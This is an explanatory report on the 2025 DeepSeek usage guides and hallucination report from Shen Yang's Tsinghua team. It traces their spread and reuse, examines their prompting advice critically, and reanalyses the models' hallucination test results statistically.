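# The 2025 DeepSeek guides and AI hallucination report by Shen Yang's team at Tsinghua University

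## Who made the DeepSeek guides, and how did they spread?

The DeepSeek guides are free Chinese-language slide decks that teach ordinary people to use the AI models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. A team led by Shen Yang, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, began releasing them in February 2025. The national press had covered the first, "DeepSeek: From Beginner to Expert", by the middle of that month. A later one, "DeepSeek and AI Hallucination", reports the team's own tests of how often four Chinese models gave false answers and gives users advice on dealing with such answers.

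DeepSeek was then less than two years old. The quantitative investment fund High-Flyer gave its new large-model unit that name in May 2023, according to Yu Lili's *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023). The company released its V3 model in December 2024 and its R1 model on 20 January 2025. A week later, DeepSeek's chatbot topped Apple's download chart, ahead of ChatGPT, according to DW's *苹果应用商店下载量超越ChatGPT，DeepSeek究竟何方神圣* (2025).

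V3 and R1 are large language models, programs that produce text by predicting what is likely to come next, based on patterns in a huge body of writing. The text a user gives the model is called the prompt. V3 is a general model that answers directly, while R1 is a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before answering. Both kinds can hallucinate, which means producing something that reads well but is false, invented or unfaithful to what the user asked.

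DeepSeek gained users faster than it could serve them. Sixth Tone's *China's Small Vendors Try to Strike It Rich on DeepSeek* describes overloaded servers, slow replies and curiosity even among people not usually interested in technology. Public bodies also adopted it quickly. On 5 February, prosecutors in the southern city of Qingyuan held a DeepSeek training seminar for their staff, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek training sessions spread across social media platforms in China* (2025). Shenzhen's Futian District introduced 70 "AI digital employees" that ran on DeepSeek, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek's popularity fuels concerns over misinformation* (2025). Newsgd's *Multiple universities in China launch DeepSeek-centered courses, exploring its further application* reports that Shenzhen University and Zhejiang University started courses. But basic tutorials were scarce, and one Shanghai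 influencer told Zou Shuo (2025), in *Tsinghua users' guide on DeepSeek goes viral*, that he began posting them for that reason.

### Shen Yang's team

Shen holds posts in Tsinghua's School of Journalism and Communication and in its College of AI. He told Zou that he had interacted with AI models and applications around 30,000 times. Other people wrote the slides in the guides, and his name appears on the covers only as part of the team's name, usually "@新媒沈阳 团队" (roughly "the New Media Shen Yang team").

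Xiang Anling gives the fullest account of the team in one of the guides, *DeepSeek如何赋能职场应用* ("How DeepSeek Empowers Workplace Applications"). Xiang lists sixteen members and their fields. Nearly all are postdoctoral researchers or current or incoming doctoral students. Short video, film, literary writing and communication analysis are fields one would expect of a group based in journalism. Others are more technical, and Zhang Jiacheng, who wrote the hallucination report, is listed under "AI evaluation". Xiang calls the group "world-class" and cites seventeen competition results in support, mostly in language processing. They include first places in a 2019 contest on detecting fake news and a 2021 contest on spotting answers that don't address the medical question asked. Such answers are close to one kind of hallucination that Zhang later tested for.

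In *DeepSeek: From Beginner to Expert* (DeepSeek从入门到精通), Yu Menglong, the postdoctoral researcher who wrote the first guide, also lists two state-funded projects from 2023, one on the risks of AI-generated content and the other on its "ideological security". So the team had some standing in evaluating AI text before DeepSeek became famous. It was still a small group led by a journalism professor, and no cover presents a guide as the work of DeepSeek or of the university as a whole.

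The public nonetheless called the guides "Tsinghua's", and the covers gave people reason to. The cover of Yu's guide names the School of Journalism and Communication, its New Media Research Centre and a Metaverse Culture Laboratory. The label fits some instalments badly. Xiang is an assistant professor at Minzu University of China as well as a Tsinghua postdoc, and the workplace guide lists Minzu first on its cover. *2025清华DeepSeek指南*, a post on Baidu's cloud platform by the blogger 公子世无双 (2025), exaggerated Tsinghua's role. It wrongly credited the first guide to the university's computer science department instead of its journalism school and claimed, also wrongly, that Tsinghua had led the development of DeepSeek itself. The post had 201 views, so it probably misled few people.

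### The series

At least five instalments exist. The third in the table below is Tao Wei's *普通人如何抓住DeepSeek红利* ("How Ordinary People Can Seize the DeepSeek Dividend"). In the fourth, *DeepSeek+DeepResearch*, a guide to academic work, He Jing (2025) promises in the subtitle to make research as simple as chatting. The last is Zhang Jiacheng's *DeepSeek与AI幻觉* ("DeepSeek and AI Hallucination", 2025).

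| Guide | Author | Dated evidence | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner guide, 104 slides | Yu Menglong, postdoctoral researcher | Press report of 13 February 2025 | Choosing a model and writing prompts |
| Workplace guide | Xiang Anling, Minzu University of China | None on the cover | Office tasks such as charts, presentations and posters |
| Dividends guide, 65 slides | Tao Wei, doctoral student | Online by 22 February 2025 | Everyday problems at work, in study, at home and with other people |
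| DeepResearch guide | He Jing, Beihang University, and postdoctoral researcher in the team | Library copy from March 2025 | Data work, academic writing and literature reviews |
| Hallucination report, 38 slides | Zhang Jiacheng, postdoctoral researcher | "February 2025" on the cover | Testing four models and advising users |

The order of the guides is partly inferred, because their covers have no series numbers. Shenzhen University's library filed He Jing's guide as Tsinghua's fourth, which would make the workplace and Dividends guides the second and third, in either order, and the hallucination report probably the fifth. The dates are too close together to confirm this. A file number on the hallucination report suggests a date of 21 February, one day before the first trace of the Dividends guide.

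The guides show signs of being made quickly. About a dozen slides in the Dividends guide, including the definition of a prompt and the list of beginners' mistakes, come from the Beginner guide with little or no change. In the DeepResearch guide, He Jing compares several tools for writing literature reviews. The slide on the tool from CNKI, China's main database of academic papers, describes a platform from the Chinese Academy of Sciences instead, evidently because someone forgot to replace the text from the previous slide.

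### How far the guides travelled

The earliest firm date is 13 February 2025, when China Daily, the state-run English-language newspaper, published Zou's report. Zou wrote that the Beginner guide "stands out" among a flood of tutorials and described it as a detailed manual for both beginners and advanced users. The Hangzhou city government's English site carried the article the same day, as EHangzhou's *Tsinghua users' guide on DeepSeek goes viral* (2025). Shenzhen Daily published a condensed version on 14 February, as *Tsinghua's DeepSeek guide goes viral* (2025). Because all three are versions of Zou's article, they do not independently confirm the guide's success.

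Zou's article is also the main source for Shen's aims. Zou paraphrases him as saying that free tutorials let the team bring the power of AI to everyone, so that people use and master it "rather than being dominated by it". Shen argued that models had become much better at grasping what people mean, but that people still have to express their needs clearly. He compared the tutorials to martial arts, saying that a person can fight without them but fights better with them. He also hoped that users would learn to make responsible choices. China Daily's global edition put the aim of bringing AI to everyone in a subheading above the article, *Tutorials on DeepSeek use gain popularity* (Zou, 2025).

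No reliable count of downloads or views has surfaced for any of the five guides, so it is unknown how many people read them. Zou gives no figure for the Beginner guide, despite the word "viral" in the headline. The large numbers in the press are for other material. A one-minute tutorial on the lifestyle app Xiaohongshu had more than 11,000 likes, and the Shanghai influencer's four videos had hundreds of thousands. A Xiaohongshu tag for a DeepSeek training course had almost 20 million views, according to China Daily's *Consumers warned over AI courses* (2025).

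Copies held by other institutions are better evidence of how the documents spread. The Beginner guide is on the website of Wuhan University of Technology, under a file number that appears to give the date 5 March 2025. Shenzhen University's library holds the DeepResearch guide, and a financial research portal that normally carries brokers' reports hosts the hallucination report. Yangzhou University's version of the workplace guide has different wording on the title page and an overview of office uses where another copy lists the team's members and prizes. The files therefore changed as they circulated, which matters to anyone who wants to hold the team to a particular slide. The copies show that the documents circulated widely among Chinese institutions within weeks, but not how many people opened the files or learned anything from them.

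### Reuse and rivals

Other teachers soon copied the material. On 28 February 2025, Chen Can and He Wentong of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' computer network centre presented a research assistant that runs on DeepSeek. Their opening slides, in *中国科技云智能科研助手deepseek版* (2025), repeat the Beginner guide's introduction to DeepSeek almost word for word. One of their few changes introduced an error. Yu had correctly called R1 a reasoning model, but Chen and He put V3 under the same heading.

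Liu Jia (2025), a master's student, reused much of the hallucination report in a lecture at the Beijing Institute of Technology on 8 June 2025, *AI的幻觉陷阱与创造力* ("AI's Hallucination Trap and Creativity"). The lecture repeats Zhang's definition of hallucination, including the colloquial gloss that it means talking nonsense with a straight face. It also repeats the examples of a diabetic who asks about replacing sugar with honey and of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition system, inventing passages in medical transcripts. The three remedies for ordinary users, the sample prompts and most of the claims about the creative value of hallucination come from the report too.

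Liu did add an American court case in which a lawyer cited six precedents that ChatGPT had made up, a short history of research on hallucination, and detailed accounts of two technical methods for detecting or correcting hallucination. But Zhang's report is not among the three entries in Liu's reference list, and Liu left out the team's test results, the most original part of the report. The audience would have heard the team's explanations and advice without learning where they came from or that the report also included measurements.

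Rival series appeared within the same month. The Xiao Rui team listed three institutions on its covers, two of them units of Peking University. In the team's 22 February deck, *DeepSeek提示词工程和落地场景*, Han, Wu and colleagues (2025) set out to correct what they saw as widespread misreadings of how to prompt R1. The series was still running on 20 May, when Zhang, Sun and Zhou (2025) opened a three-day course for teachers and academics with *DeepSeek在教育和学术领域的应用场景与案例（上）*.

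At Xiamen University, the associate professor Lin Ziyu planned four reports, for the general public, universities, companies and government departments. The one for universities, *DeepSeek大模型赋能高校教学和科研* (Lin, 2025), is dated 25 February. A year later, Lin gave the 129th lecture of the series. In its slides, *大模型概念、技术与应用实践* (Lin, 2026), Lin claims more than 10 million views across the internet, counting only the Xiamen material. The slides also repeat, nearly word for word, the Beginner guide's advice on how prompts for reasoning and general models should differ. Through this competitor's material, some of the Tsinghua team's text may have reached more people than a count of its own downloads would show.

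### Resale and promotion

Paid DeepSeek lessons and tutorials appeared alongside the free guides. Global Times found that by 6 February more than 1,000 people had paid 20 yuan, a little under three dollars, for a list of 100 DeepSeek prompts. It also reported that one buyer of such courses had complained of getting only a copy of public material. Sixth Tone examined a bundle of tutorials on the second-hand platform Xianyu, where such bundles usually cost between 1 and 10 yuan. It had sold over 900 times, and some of its files were copies of free articles. On 24 February China Daily reported experts' warnings against paying for such courses and pointed to free lectures and guides from Tsinghua and Zhejiang universities. None of the three outlets identified the Tsinghua slides among the goods for sale. Someone probably sold them, but no documented case has come up.

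The same press coverage contains no criticism of the Tsinghua label or of the advertising in the guides. The Dividends guide includes a slide advertising a tool that writes commentaries in a minute. He Jing recommends Yuanzhi, a program for literature reviews that comes in basic, enhanced and professional versions, and credits it to experts from Tsinghua and Beihang. He Jing also claims that Yuanzhi "precisely avoids" hallucination because it uses a real database and expert-designed prompts.

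Zhang's report on hallucination also closes with Yuanzhi, followed by a video platform, more than 200 digital humans, a humanoid robot and over 300 AI-made short dramas. The commentary tool, Yuanzhi and the video platform share one web domain. The team was warning the public about hallucination while promoting a product as a cure for it, and readers of the free slides had reason to know that. This doesn't make the guides' advice wrong, and rivals did much the same, since the Peking-labelled decks promote a textbook, and Zhang, Sun and Zhou printed a WeChat contact for their team's assistant.

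Without an original copy for comparison, it is unclear whether Shen's team made the advertisement on the thank-you slide of the archived hallucination report. The slide invites readers to scan a code to add a WeChat contact, and to follow a video channel named "曾哥聊AI获客", or "Brother Zeng on winning customers with AI". None of the sixteen members on Xiang's list has the surname Zeng, and a channel about finding customers seems out of place for a university research group. Both points suggest that someone who passed the file on added or altered the slide. However, the team's own adverts come directly before it, so the team could have included this one too.

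## What do the guides teach, and do they guard against invented output?

The guides mostly teach prompt writing: which model to ask, how much instruction to give it and how to split a large job into small ones. They also warn about hallucination, and the warnings in the Beginner guide are sensible. But several sample prompts in the series ask for facts, quotations or testimonials that the user hasn't supplied, and a model can often meet such a request only by making them up.

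### Matching the prompt to the model

Yu tells readers to choose a model by the type of task, not by its popularity. Reasoning models such as R1 suit mathematics, logic and code, while general models suit creative writing, conversation and open questions. A reasoning model has already learned to work in steps, so the user should state the goal briefly and leave the steps to the model. Spelling them out may even limit its performance. A general model may skip part of an argument, so the user should ask for explicit steps and give an example.

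In one example, Yu gives two prompts for Pythagoras' theorem. The prompt for a reasoning model is just "Prove Pythagoras' theorem", and Yu warns against adding instructions such as "first draw a diagram, then list the formula". The prompt for a general model asks for a derivation in three steps and supplies the first, drawing a right-angled triangle.

Yu leaves out the other two steps, but a standard proof shows what they could be. Let the short sides be *a* and *b* and the longest side *c*. Four copies of the triangle fit inside a square of side *a* + *b*, leaving a tilted square of side *c* in the middle. The area of the large square is therefore both (*a* + *b*)² and 4 × ½*ab* + *c*². Expanding the first expression gives *a*² + 2*ab* + *b*², and subtracting 2*ab* from both leaves *a*² + *b*² = *c*². A model that goes straight from the drawing to the formula skips the comparison of areas,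 which is the actual proof.

Yu's scheme is sometimes inconsistent. One slide lists poetry as a weakness of reasoning models, but the next comparison describes those models as having real creativity and a better grasp of emotion, and fast models as lacking both. A beginner who wants a poem therefore gets opposite recommendations from neighbouring slides.

Yu also gives "need formulas" for five kinds of request. The formula for decisions is goal + options + criteria. In the example, the goal is to cut logistics costs. The options are to build regional warehouses, which cost a lot at first but less in the long run, or to pay an outside partner as needed. The criterion is total cost over five years, and the model must recommend the better option.

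The formula is useful because it makes users decide what would count as a good answer. But the sample prompt contains no prices or volumes, so the user has to add them later or get an answer based on assumed figures. Yu's verification sample has the same flaw, because the user asks the model to recalculate a p-value but supplies only a one-sentence conclusion from a paper, not the data needed to calculate it. The analysis sample is better because the user attaches a file of sales figures.

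### Prompt chains and their acronyms

For longer work, Yu recommends prompt chains, in which each prompt builds on earlier answers. One framework for these chains, SPECTRA, has seven stages. The user asks the model to divide the task into three to five parts and rank them. The model breaks the top-ranked part into two or three concrete actions, explains how the parts depend on each other and drafts a timetable. It then gives each part an "attention score" from 1 to 10, which Yu presents as a way to allocate computing resources. After finishing each part, the model assesses the result and adjusts the plan.

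Most of this is ordinary project planning, and splitting up a long job gives the user more chances to catch a mistake. The attention score is doubtful because a number typed into a chat doesn't set how much computing the model uses, though it may affect how much the model writes.

The guide contains nineteen such acronyms. Yu links many of them to theories from linguistics or cognitive science but reports no tests of them against a plain prompt or against each other. The guide mentions an evaluation system with 26 indicators, but that is for rating AI-generated content, and Yu gives no results from it.

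On a late slide, Yu claims without a source that people account for about 65% of the quality of what they produce with AI. Yu puts the human share at 70% for input and 90% for revision, and the machine's share at 80% for basic ability, which leaves people 20%. Those three human shares average 60%, and Yu doesn't explain the difference.

### What Yu teaches about error

Yu lists the "hallucination trap" among beginners' mistakes. The signs are facts or figures that nobody can verify, expert-sounding terms that don't exist, and overly specific predictions about uncertain events. Yu recommends four countermeasures:

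- encourage the model to state when it is uncertain
- ask it to separate known facts from conjecture
- ask it to check information from several angles or sources
- require it to cite its sources, so that the user can check them.

Yu says models hallucinate when they fill gaps in their information with probable text. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) similarly attributes the problem to training that teaches a model to continue a text plausibly, whether or not the result is true. There is also some support for asking a model about its uncertainty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites evidence that models' answers to questions, and their internal activity, give some indication of whether they are right.

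The last two countermeasures depend on what the model can consult. Without web search or documents, a model that "checks several sources" draws on the same training each time, and it may invent the citations. Yu gives stronger advice outside the slide on the hallucination trap. On the slide about bias, Yu tells readers to cross-check important information, and on a later one recommends giving the model reference material and requiring it to answer from that. *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025) puts a similar step first in its list of five ways to reduce unsupported claims and fabricated citations.

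Yu also sorts hallucinations into five types and rates each one on several abilities. The table below shows where the ratings are lowest.

| Type | Relevant data | Lowest-rated abilities | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misused data | Available | Comprehension | Details are wrong or the answer only partly fits |
| Misunderstood context | Available | Grasp of context | The answer misses the point of the question |
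| Missing information | Unavailable | Use of outside information | The model fails to find or include what it needs |
| Faulty reasoning | Partly available | Logic and abstraction | The argument has gaps or false assumptions |
| Pure invention | Unavailable | Comprehension, use of outside information, logic | The content is entirely fictitious |

Yu doesn't explain where the ratings came from. The types are also hard to tell apart, because users can't see what data the model had. A wrong sales figure looks the same whether the model misread a real number or invented one. Still, the list can suggest a next step. If the model misunderstood the question, rewording it may help, and if the model lacked information, the user can supply a document.

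The remarks on ethics are uneven. Yu claims that fast models raise "almost no" ethical problems because they are controlled tools, while slow, reasoning models raise questions of autonomy and control. But a fast model can also leak private information, repeat prejudice or help a fraudster, and Yu's own slide on ethical limits lists privacy, discrimination and misuse as concerns for AI in general. On that slide, Yu advises users to keep requests legal, not to try to get around safety mechanisms, and to ask the model to assess the social effects of its suggestions.

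### Templates that ask for missing facts

Much of the second half of the Beginner guide consists of templates for marketing and social media, some of which undermine the earlier warnings. In a template for sales copy, the user requests two or three customer testimonials or pieces of data, with specific numbers and "real feelings". Its example is that 90% of users report a clear effect. The template has a slot for the product's name but none for customer data. In a sample prompt for the lifestyle app Xiaohongshu, the user requests a product review that includes the writer's genuine feelings after using the product. The model hasn't used the product, so unless the user describes the experience, the review will be invented, and shoppers may rely on it.

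A template for long WeChat articles requires three or four main arguments, each with two typical cases (at least six in total), data from an authoritative source and an expert's opinion. Yu adds a note to make sure the data sources are reliable but doesn't suggest where to find them. The template for annual work reports has a better safeguard, an instruction for the user to identify the source and basis of the figures.

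Other templates set targets that a chatbot can't easily measure. Product copy must reach a certain Flesch–Kincaid readability level, and a brand story must score between 0.6 and 0.8 on VADER, a tool for measuring sentiment. Both were designed for English, so they don't suit Chinese copy. A model that doesn't run these tools can only estimate whether its text meets the targets.

### A proposal in one hour

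The warnings and the examples conflict most clearly in the Dividends guide. Tao imagines an employee who learns at 3:05 p.m. that a 10,000-character proposal for a "smart logistics park" is due at 4:00. The employee has outdated templates and scattered meeting notes, and knows little about the technology. Tao's plan takes 55 minutes: five for a framework, 20 for the main sections, 20 for supporting material such as policy and risks, and ten for polishing and formatting. Tao advises reaching the required length first and refining the content only if time remains.

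When data are missing, Tao tells the user to have the model invent plausible values and mark them "example". The formatting advice is to use tables, charts and numbered lists to hide thin content, and to enlarge headings and widen spacing to add pages. To show official backing, the user asks the model to give the original text and document numbers of five national policies from 2023 that support smart logistics parks, and to explain how they guide the project.

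The request for policies is the riskiest part of the prompt. A Chinese official document number typically combines an abbreviation for the issuing body, a year and a serial number. A model can easily imitate that pattern, but to give the right number it must have learned it accurately or look it up. Tao doesn't tell the user to turn on web search or supply the policies. The prompt also asks for five suitable policies, whether or not five exist, and doesn't say the model may list fewer. If the model can identify only three, it can reach five only by inventing two.

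Research on code points to the same risk. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) compared 17 models and found the most fabrication when requests presented the task as settled, routine work. Two such framings produced hallucination rates of 64% and 63%. Differences between requests explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15% for differences between models. Tao's prompt concerns policy documents rather than code, but it also takes for granted that what it requests exists.

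At the end of the hour, the user asks the model to find logical gaps in the proposal and prepare answers to three likely objections. This may improve the argument, but it is a poor way to catch false references. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026), all seven models tested had their highest hallucination rate when a true claim came with a fabricated citation. Real citations also raised the rate for true claims in six of the seven, by 2.8 (DeepSeek V3.2) to 15.6 (GPT 5.4 mini) percentage points. Fabricated citations sometimes had the opposite effect and seemed to make a model more careful, so a user can't count on either result.

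Tao's labelling rule offers some protection. Placeholder figures are normal in drafts, and a label lets the client see that a number may not be real. But "example" doesn't clearly mean "invented", and Tao says the label is there to keep the user from taking the blame. Tao also applies the rule only to data, not to the policies, where a label would defeat the purpose of citing them.

Tao names asking questions and judging answers as the two keys to using DeepSeek well. The Dividends guide repeats Yu's slide on the hallucination trap and urges people to act as gatekeepers of AI output. Some of its scenarios suit that advice. In one, a student loses track of a calculus lesson and asks for the missing steps in differentiating *x*² + *xy* + *y*³ = 0. Differentiating each term gives 2*x* + *y* + *x*(d*y*/d*x*) + 3*y*²(d*y*/d*x*) = 0. Solving for d*y*/d*x* gives the answer on the teacher's board,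 (−2*x* − *y*)/(*x* + 3*y*²). The student can check every line. The one-hour plan has no such check, because the employee never looks up the policies.

Tao's own numbers would also fail the test of judging answers. In a scenario about a working mother's morning, Tao claims that her stress will fall by 65% and that she will use her time 40% better. In another, about a pregnant woman stranded by a typhoon, DeepSeek supposedly makes the rescue response 3.2 times faster and cuts property losses by 78%. Tao gives no source or baseline for these figures and doesn't label them "example". The typhoon slide also has DeepSeek coordinating rescue teams and using drones to survey routes, which nobody can arrange by typing into a public chatbot. Someone who believed this in a real emergency could lose time.

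### Checking output at work

Xiang ends the fuller copy of the workplace guide with a table of ten risks. It covers data leaks, bias, legal compliance and the cost of running a model, but has no entry for false facts or invented sources. Xiang recommends that people review AI-generated content for unsuitable or unlawful material and use their own judgement as a second check on important decisions. Xiang also advises users to learn the model's limits and find another solution when a task exceeds them. These habits would catch some hallucinations, but a reviewer looking for such material could easily miss a false statistic. The shorter copy omits the table.

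Xiang also claims that R1 can check its own facts to some degree and is better than V3 at correcting errors as it writes. The guide cites no test of this, though Zhang measured R1's error rate in the hallucination report. The table containing the claim has a stray reference number, 18, but the guide has no reference list. Someone may have pasted the text from a tool that adds citations.

A prompt for making presentations requests at least five research reports, with summaries and web addresses. This resembles Tao's request for policies but is safer with web search on, because the user can open each address. Xiang's prompt requires reliable sources but also includes an instruction to hide signs that AI wrote the text, which could make colleagues less likely to check it.

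The guide's most rigorous checks are for market research with simulated consumers. Xiang suggests asking experts to rate how reasonable the answers are, comparing the spread of answers with that of a real survey, and testing blind whether specialists can tell AI answers from human ones. All three compare the output with something outside the model, but they are far more work than most office users could manage, and Xiang reports no results from them.

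### Does the prompting advice still work?

Research from 2025 and 2026 broadly supports Yu's distinction between the two kinds of model. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave three small models school mathematics problems. Mathstral, a model tuned for mathematical reasoning, got 83.8% right when given only the problem, but never more than 74.2% when also given worked examples from the dataset. Llama 3.1, a general model, improved from 67.3% to 81.4% when the researchers added "Let's think step by step". The same phrase raised Mathstral's score by only 2.3 points.

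Those models are much smaller than R1, but other work supports the same conclusion. *Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems* (2025) repeats advice to give reasoning models straightforward prompts, because step-by-step prompting may hinder them. Xiang similarly advises R1 users to leave out roles, examples and elaborate structure, but to supply any background the model needs. Simple prompts are not a universal rule, however. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found that politeness and limits on the form of an answer sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, and concluded that it is hard to know in advance what will work on a particular question.

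The evidence for named frameworks is weaker. Xiang places CO-STAR (context, objective, style, tone, audience, response) at the top of ten levels of prompting skill. *Structured Intent as a Protocol-Like Communication Layer* (Peng, 2026) compared it with two other frameworks and with one-sentence prompts on 60 writing tasks. The three frameworks scored between 4.93 and 4.98 out of 5 for how well the output matched the user's goal, so the choice among them hardly mattered. Structured prompts raised the score by about one point for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the lowest starting score, but by only 0.2 for Claude Sonnet 4, which had the highest.

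Peng's results call for some caution because Peng works for the company behind one of the frameworks, a single AI model did all the scoring, and the scores were so close to the maximum that they left little room to find differences. In a separate trial with 50 people, an AI tool that expanded short requests into structured prompts cut the average number of exchanges from 4.05 to 1.62. This suggests that structured prompts save effort, though users may not need to memorise a framework to write them.

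Long templates can also make answers worse. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model using one reasoning framework solved a test problem every time with a ten-line prompt, but at most 30% of the time when the framework was part of a 60-line prompt from a working product. Instructions added to the longer prompt over time made the model commit to an answer before reasoning. The result covers only one problem and one product, but it supports Yu's early advice to keep prompts short and stress two or three requirements. Yu does not follow this advice in later templates, such as the one for a marketing plan, which has twelve numbered sections.

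Newer models have overtaken the ones in these experiments, and Peng's results suggest that frameworks may matter less as models improve. Clear goals and relevant background remain useful because they give the model information it would otherwise lack. But a prompt that scores well can still produce false output. Peng's judge assessed whether a text met the user's likely goal, so a proposal could score well even if none of its five policies existed.

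## How often did the models hallucinate in the team's tests?

On 100 everyday prompts, each of the four models hallucinated in at most 3% of its answers. On 300 factual questions, the rates ranged from 19% for Doubao, a chatbot from TikTok's owner ByteDance, to almost 30% for DeepSeek-V3. Zhang calls the results preliminary. The results are good evidence that Doubao did better than V3 on those questions, but several gaps between models are too small to support the full ranking.

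### What Zhang counted as a hallucination

Zhang distinguishes factual hallucinations, which contradict verifiable facts about the world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the user's instruction or the context.

The question of whether people with diabetes can eat honey instead of sugar illustrates both kinds of hallucination. A model might answer that they can, because honey is natural and helps keep blood sugar stable. This is a factual hallucination, since honey is full of fructose and glucose and raises blood sugar. Another answer might be that honey is rich in vitamins and minerals, supports immunity and is therefore healthy. Zhang finds no factual error in this answer but counts it as a faithfulness hallucination because it doesn't address diabetes. However, honey contains only traces of vitamins and minerals, so this answer is also somewhat inaccurate.

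The division is common in research on hallucination. It is also easier to use than the Beginner guide's five types, because a user can check an answer against a reliable source and against the question without knowing what data the model had.

Zhang names four causes:

- biased data: the model amplifies errors or one-sided views in its training material, such as outdated medical papers
- poor generalisation: the model struggles with complex situations outside that material, such as how melting Antarctic ice will affect African farming
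- fixed knowledge: the model relies on what it stored during training, so it may invent events from after 2023
- misread intent: a vague request, such as "introduce deep learning", leaves the model to improvise.

These are all plausible, but the first three explain why a model lacks the right answer and not why it gives a wrong one. A model with outdated information could respond that it has no information about recent events. Whether it does depends largely on how its developers trained it to handle uncertainty, which the list omits.

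### The two tests

For the first test, the team generated 100 general prompts meant to resemble ordinary use. People judged and labelled the answers and cross-checked the labels. For the second, the team randomly drew 300 questions on health, science, history, culture, music and other subjects, and compared the models' answers with the correct ones. The counts in the table are calculated from Zhang's percentages. The last column is a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates consistent with the result.

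| Model | Everyday prompts | Factual questions | Count out of 300 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2% | 29.67% | 89 | 24.5–34.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Max (Alibaba) | 2% | 27.67% | 83 | 22.6–32.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3% | 22.33% | 67 | 17.6–27.0% |
| Doubao | 0 | 19% | 57 | 14.6–23.4% |

Both columns are poor estimates of how often a user would meet a hallucination. The everyday rates may be too low, because a reviewer without an answer key can count only the falsehoods they notice. The factual rates are probably higher than a user would see in daily use, because the team chose questions designed to expose errors.

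One of these questions was why Li Kui wreaked havoc on Mount Wutai in *Water Margin*, a classic Chinese novel about a band of outlaws. In the novel, another outlaw, Lu Zhishen, does this. V3's answer was that Li Kui got drunk and blundered into the temple. R1's was that he stormed up the mountain to confront Song Jiang, the outlaws' leader, because he wrongly believed Song had abducted a woman. Qwen2.5-Max's was that he thought people in the temple were bullying Lu Zhishen and went to help. Only Doubao rejected the premise. It named Lu and explained that he couldn't bear the monastery's rules, drank, ate meat and injured monks.

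Two of the wrong answers include real details from the novel. The drunkenness comes from Lu's story. Li Kui does confront Song Jiang over an abduction that an impostor committed, but this happens at the outlaws' base, not on Mount Wutai. Someone who half remembers the book could easily find either answer convincing.

Other sample questions are harder to interpret. For one, the models had to name the song that contains some lines praising Mao Zedong, and by Zhang's answer key all four named the wrong song. This looks like an ordinary memory error, but it counts as a hallucination, as the invented Li Kui episodes do. For another, they had to explain why Xiaoming, whose eyes always open wide at the sight of money, is still blinded by it. This question plays on two Chinese expressions and has no factual answer, so the score depends on what the annotators accepted as a sensible reply.

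### How much the samples can show

Doubao's zero on everyday prompts is compatible with a true hallucination rate of up to about 3%. At a rate of 3%, the chance of no hallucinations in 100 independent answers would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%.

The differences between models in this test are equally weak evidence. If two equally reliable models produce three hallucinations between them in 200 answers, all three will come from the same model about a quarter of the time. R1's three against Doubao's zero could therefore easily be chance, and R1's three against V3's two is almost no evidence that one is more reliable than the other.

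The 300 factual questions allow a better comparison. A simple method treats the results for two models as independent samples and divides the gap between their rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, by its standard error:

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/300 + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/300]

If two models were equally good, *z* would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only 5% of the time. The gap between V3 and Doubao is 0.107, with a standard error of 0.035, so *z* is about 3.1, which shows a clear difference. For V3 and R1, *z* is about 2.1, which is borderline, and for R1 and Doubao it is about 1.0, which is no evidence of a difference. Four models make six pairs, so one pair could exceed the usual threshold by chance. A standard correction for six comparisons raises the threshold to about 2.6, and only the difference between V3 and Doubao exceeds it.

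But the samples weren't independent, because the models answered the same questions. McNemar's test, the standard choice for such paired data, uses only the questions that one model got wrong and the other got right. Let *b* be the number that only V3 got wrong and *c* the number that only R1 got wrong. Questions that both missed cancel out, so *b* − *c* = 89 − 67 = 22. The test statistic is *z* = (*b* − *c*)/√(*b* + *c*).

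Zhang doesn't report *b* + *c*, but it must be between 22 and 156. If V3 missed every question that R1 missed, *b* + *c* is 22 and *z* is 4.7. If they never missed the same question, *b* + *c* is 89 + 67 = 156 and *z* is 1.8. The table uses the same method for other pairs.

| Pair | Gap in wrong answers | *z*, independent samples | Possible *z*, paired test |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 and Doubao | 32 | 3.1 | 2.6 to 5.7 |
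| Qwen2.5-Max and Doubao | 26 | 2.5 | 2.2 to 5.1 |
| V3 and R1 | 22 | 2.1 | 1.8 to 4.7 |
| R1 and Doubao | 10 | 1.0 | 0.9 to 3.2 |

Doubao's lead over V3 therefore holds however the errors overlapped. Models tend to get the same hard questions wrong, as several did with the song, so the paired result for V3 and R1 is probably above 2. R1 probably did better than V3 on this kind of question, but confirming that would require the results for each question.

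### What the slides leave out

Zhang gives totals and a few examples, but not the full question set or the source of the 300 questions. The slides also contain no scoring rules, so it is unclear whether "I don't know" counted as a hallucination, a correct answer or neither, or how the annotators marked partly right answers.

Zhang mentions cross-checking but doesn't say how often the annotators agreed, which matters most where the gaps between models are small. If two annotators disagreed on 5% of the answers, that would be 15 answers per model, more than the ten-answer gap between R1 and Doubao.

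The team also left out model settings, including which version of Doubao it tested and whether it used the public apps. A later slide shows that web search was off for the two DeepSeek models, whose hallucination rates fell when the team turned it on. The team doesn't say whether search was on for Qwen2.5-Max or Doubao. If Doubao could search the web, that may partly explain its lead.

A small research group can report these details. In *Survey on Hallucination in Reasoning Large Language Model*, Liu, Lu and Wei tested six reasoning models on 50 multiple-choice questions about classic books. They printed their prompt, asked each question in a separate conversation and finished all the tests within seven days. A second researcher independently coded 60 of the 300 responses, and the two sets of codes had a kappa of 0.76, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Zhang's slides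 include no comparable figure for judging the labels.

### Does reasoning reduce hallucination?

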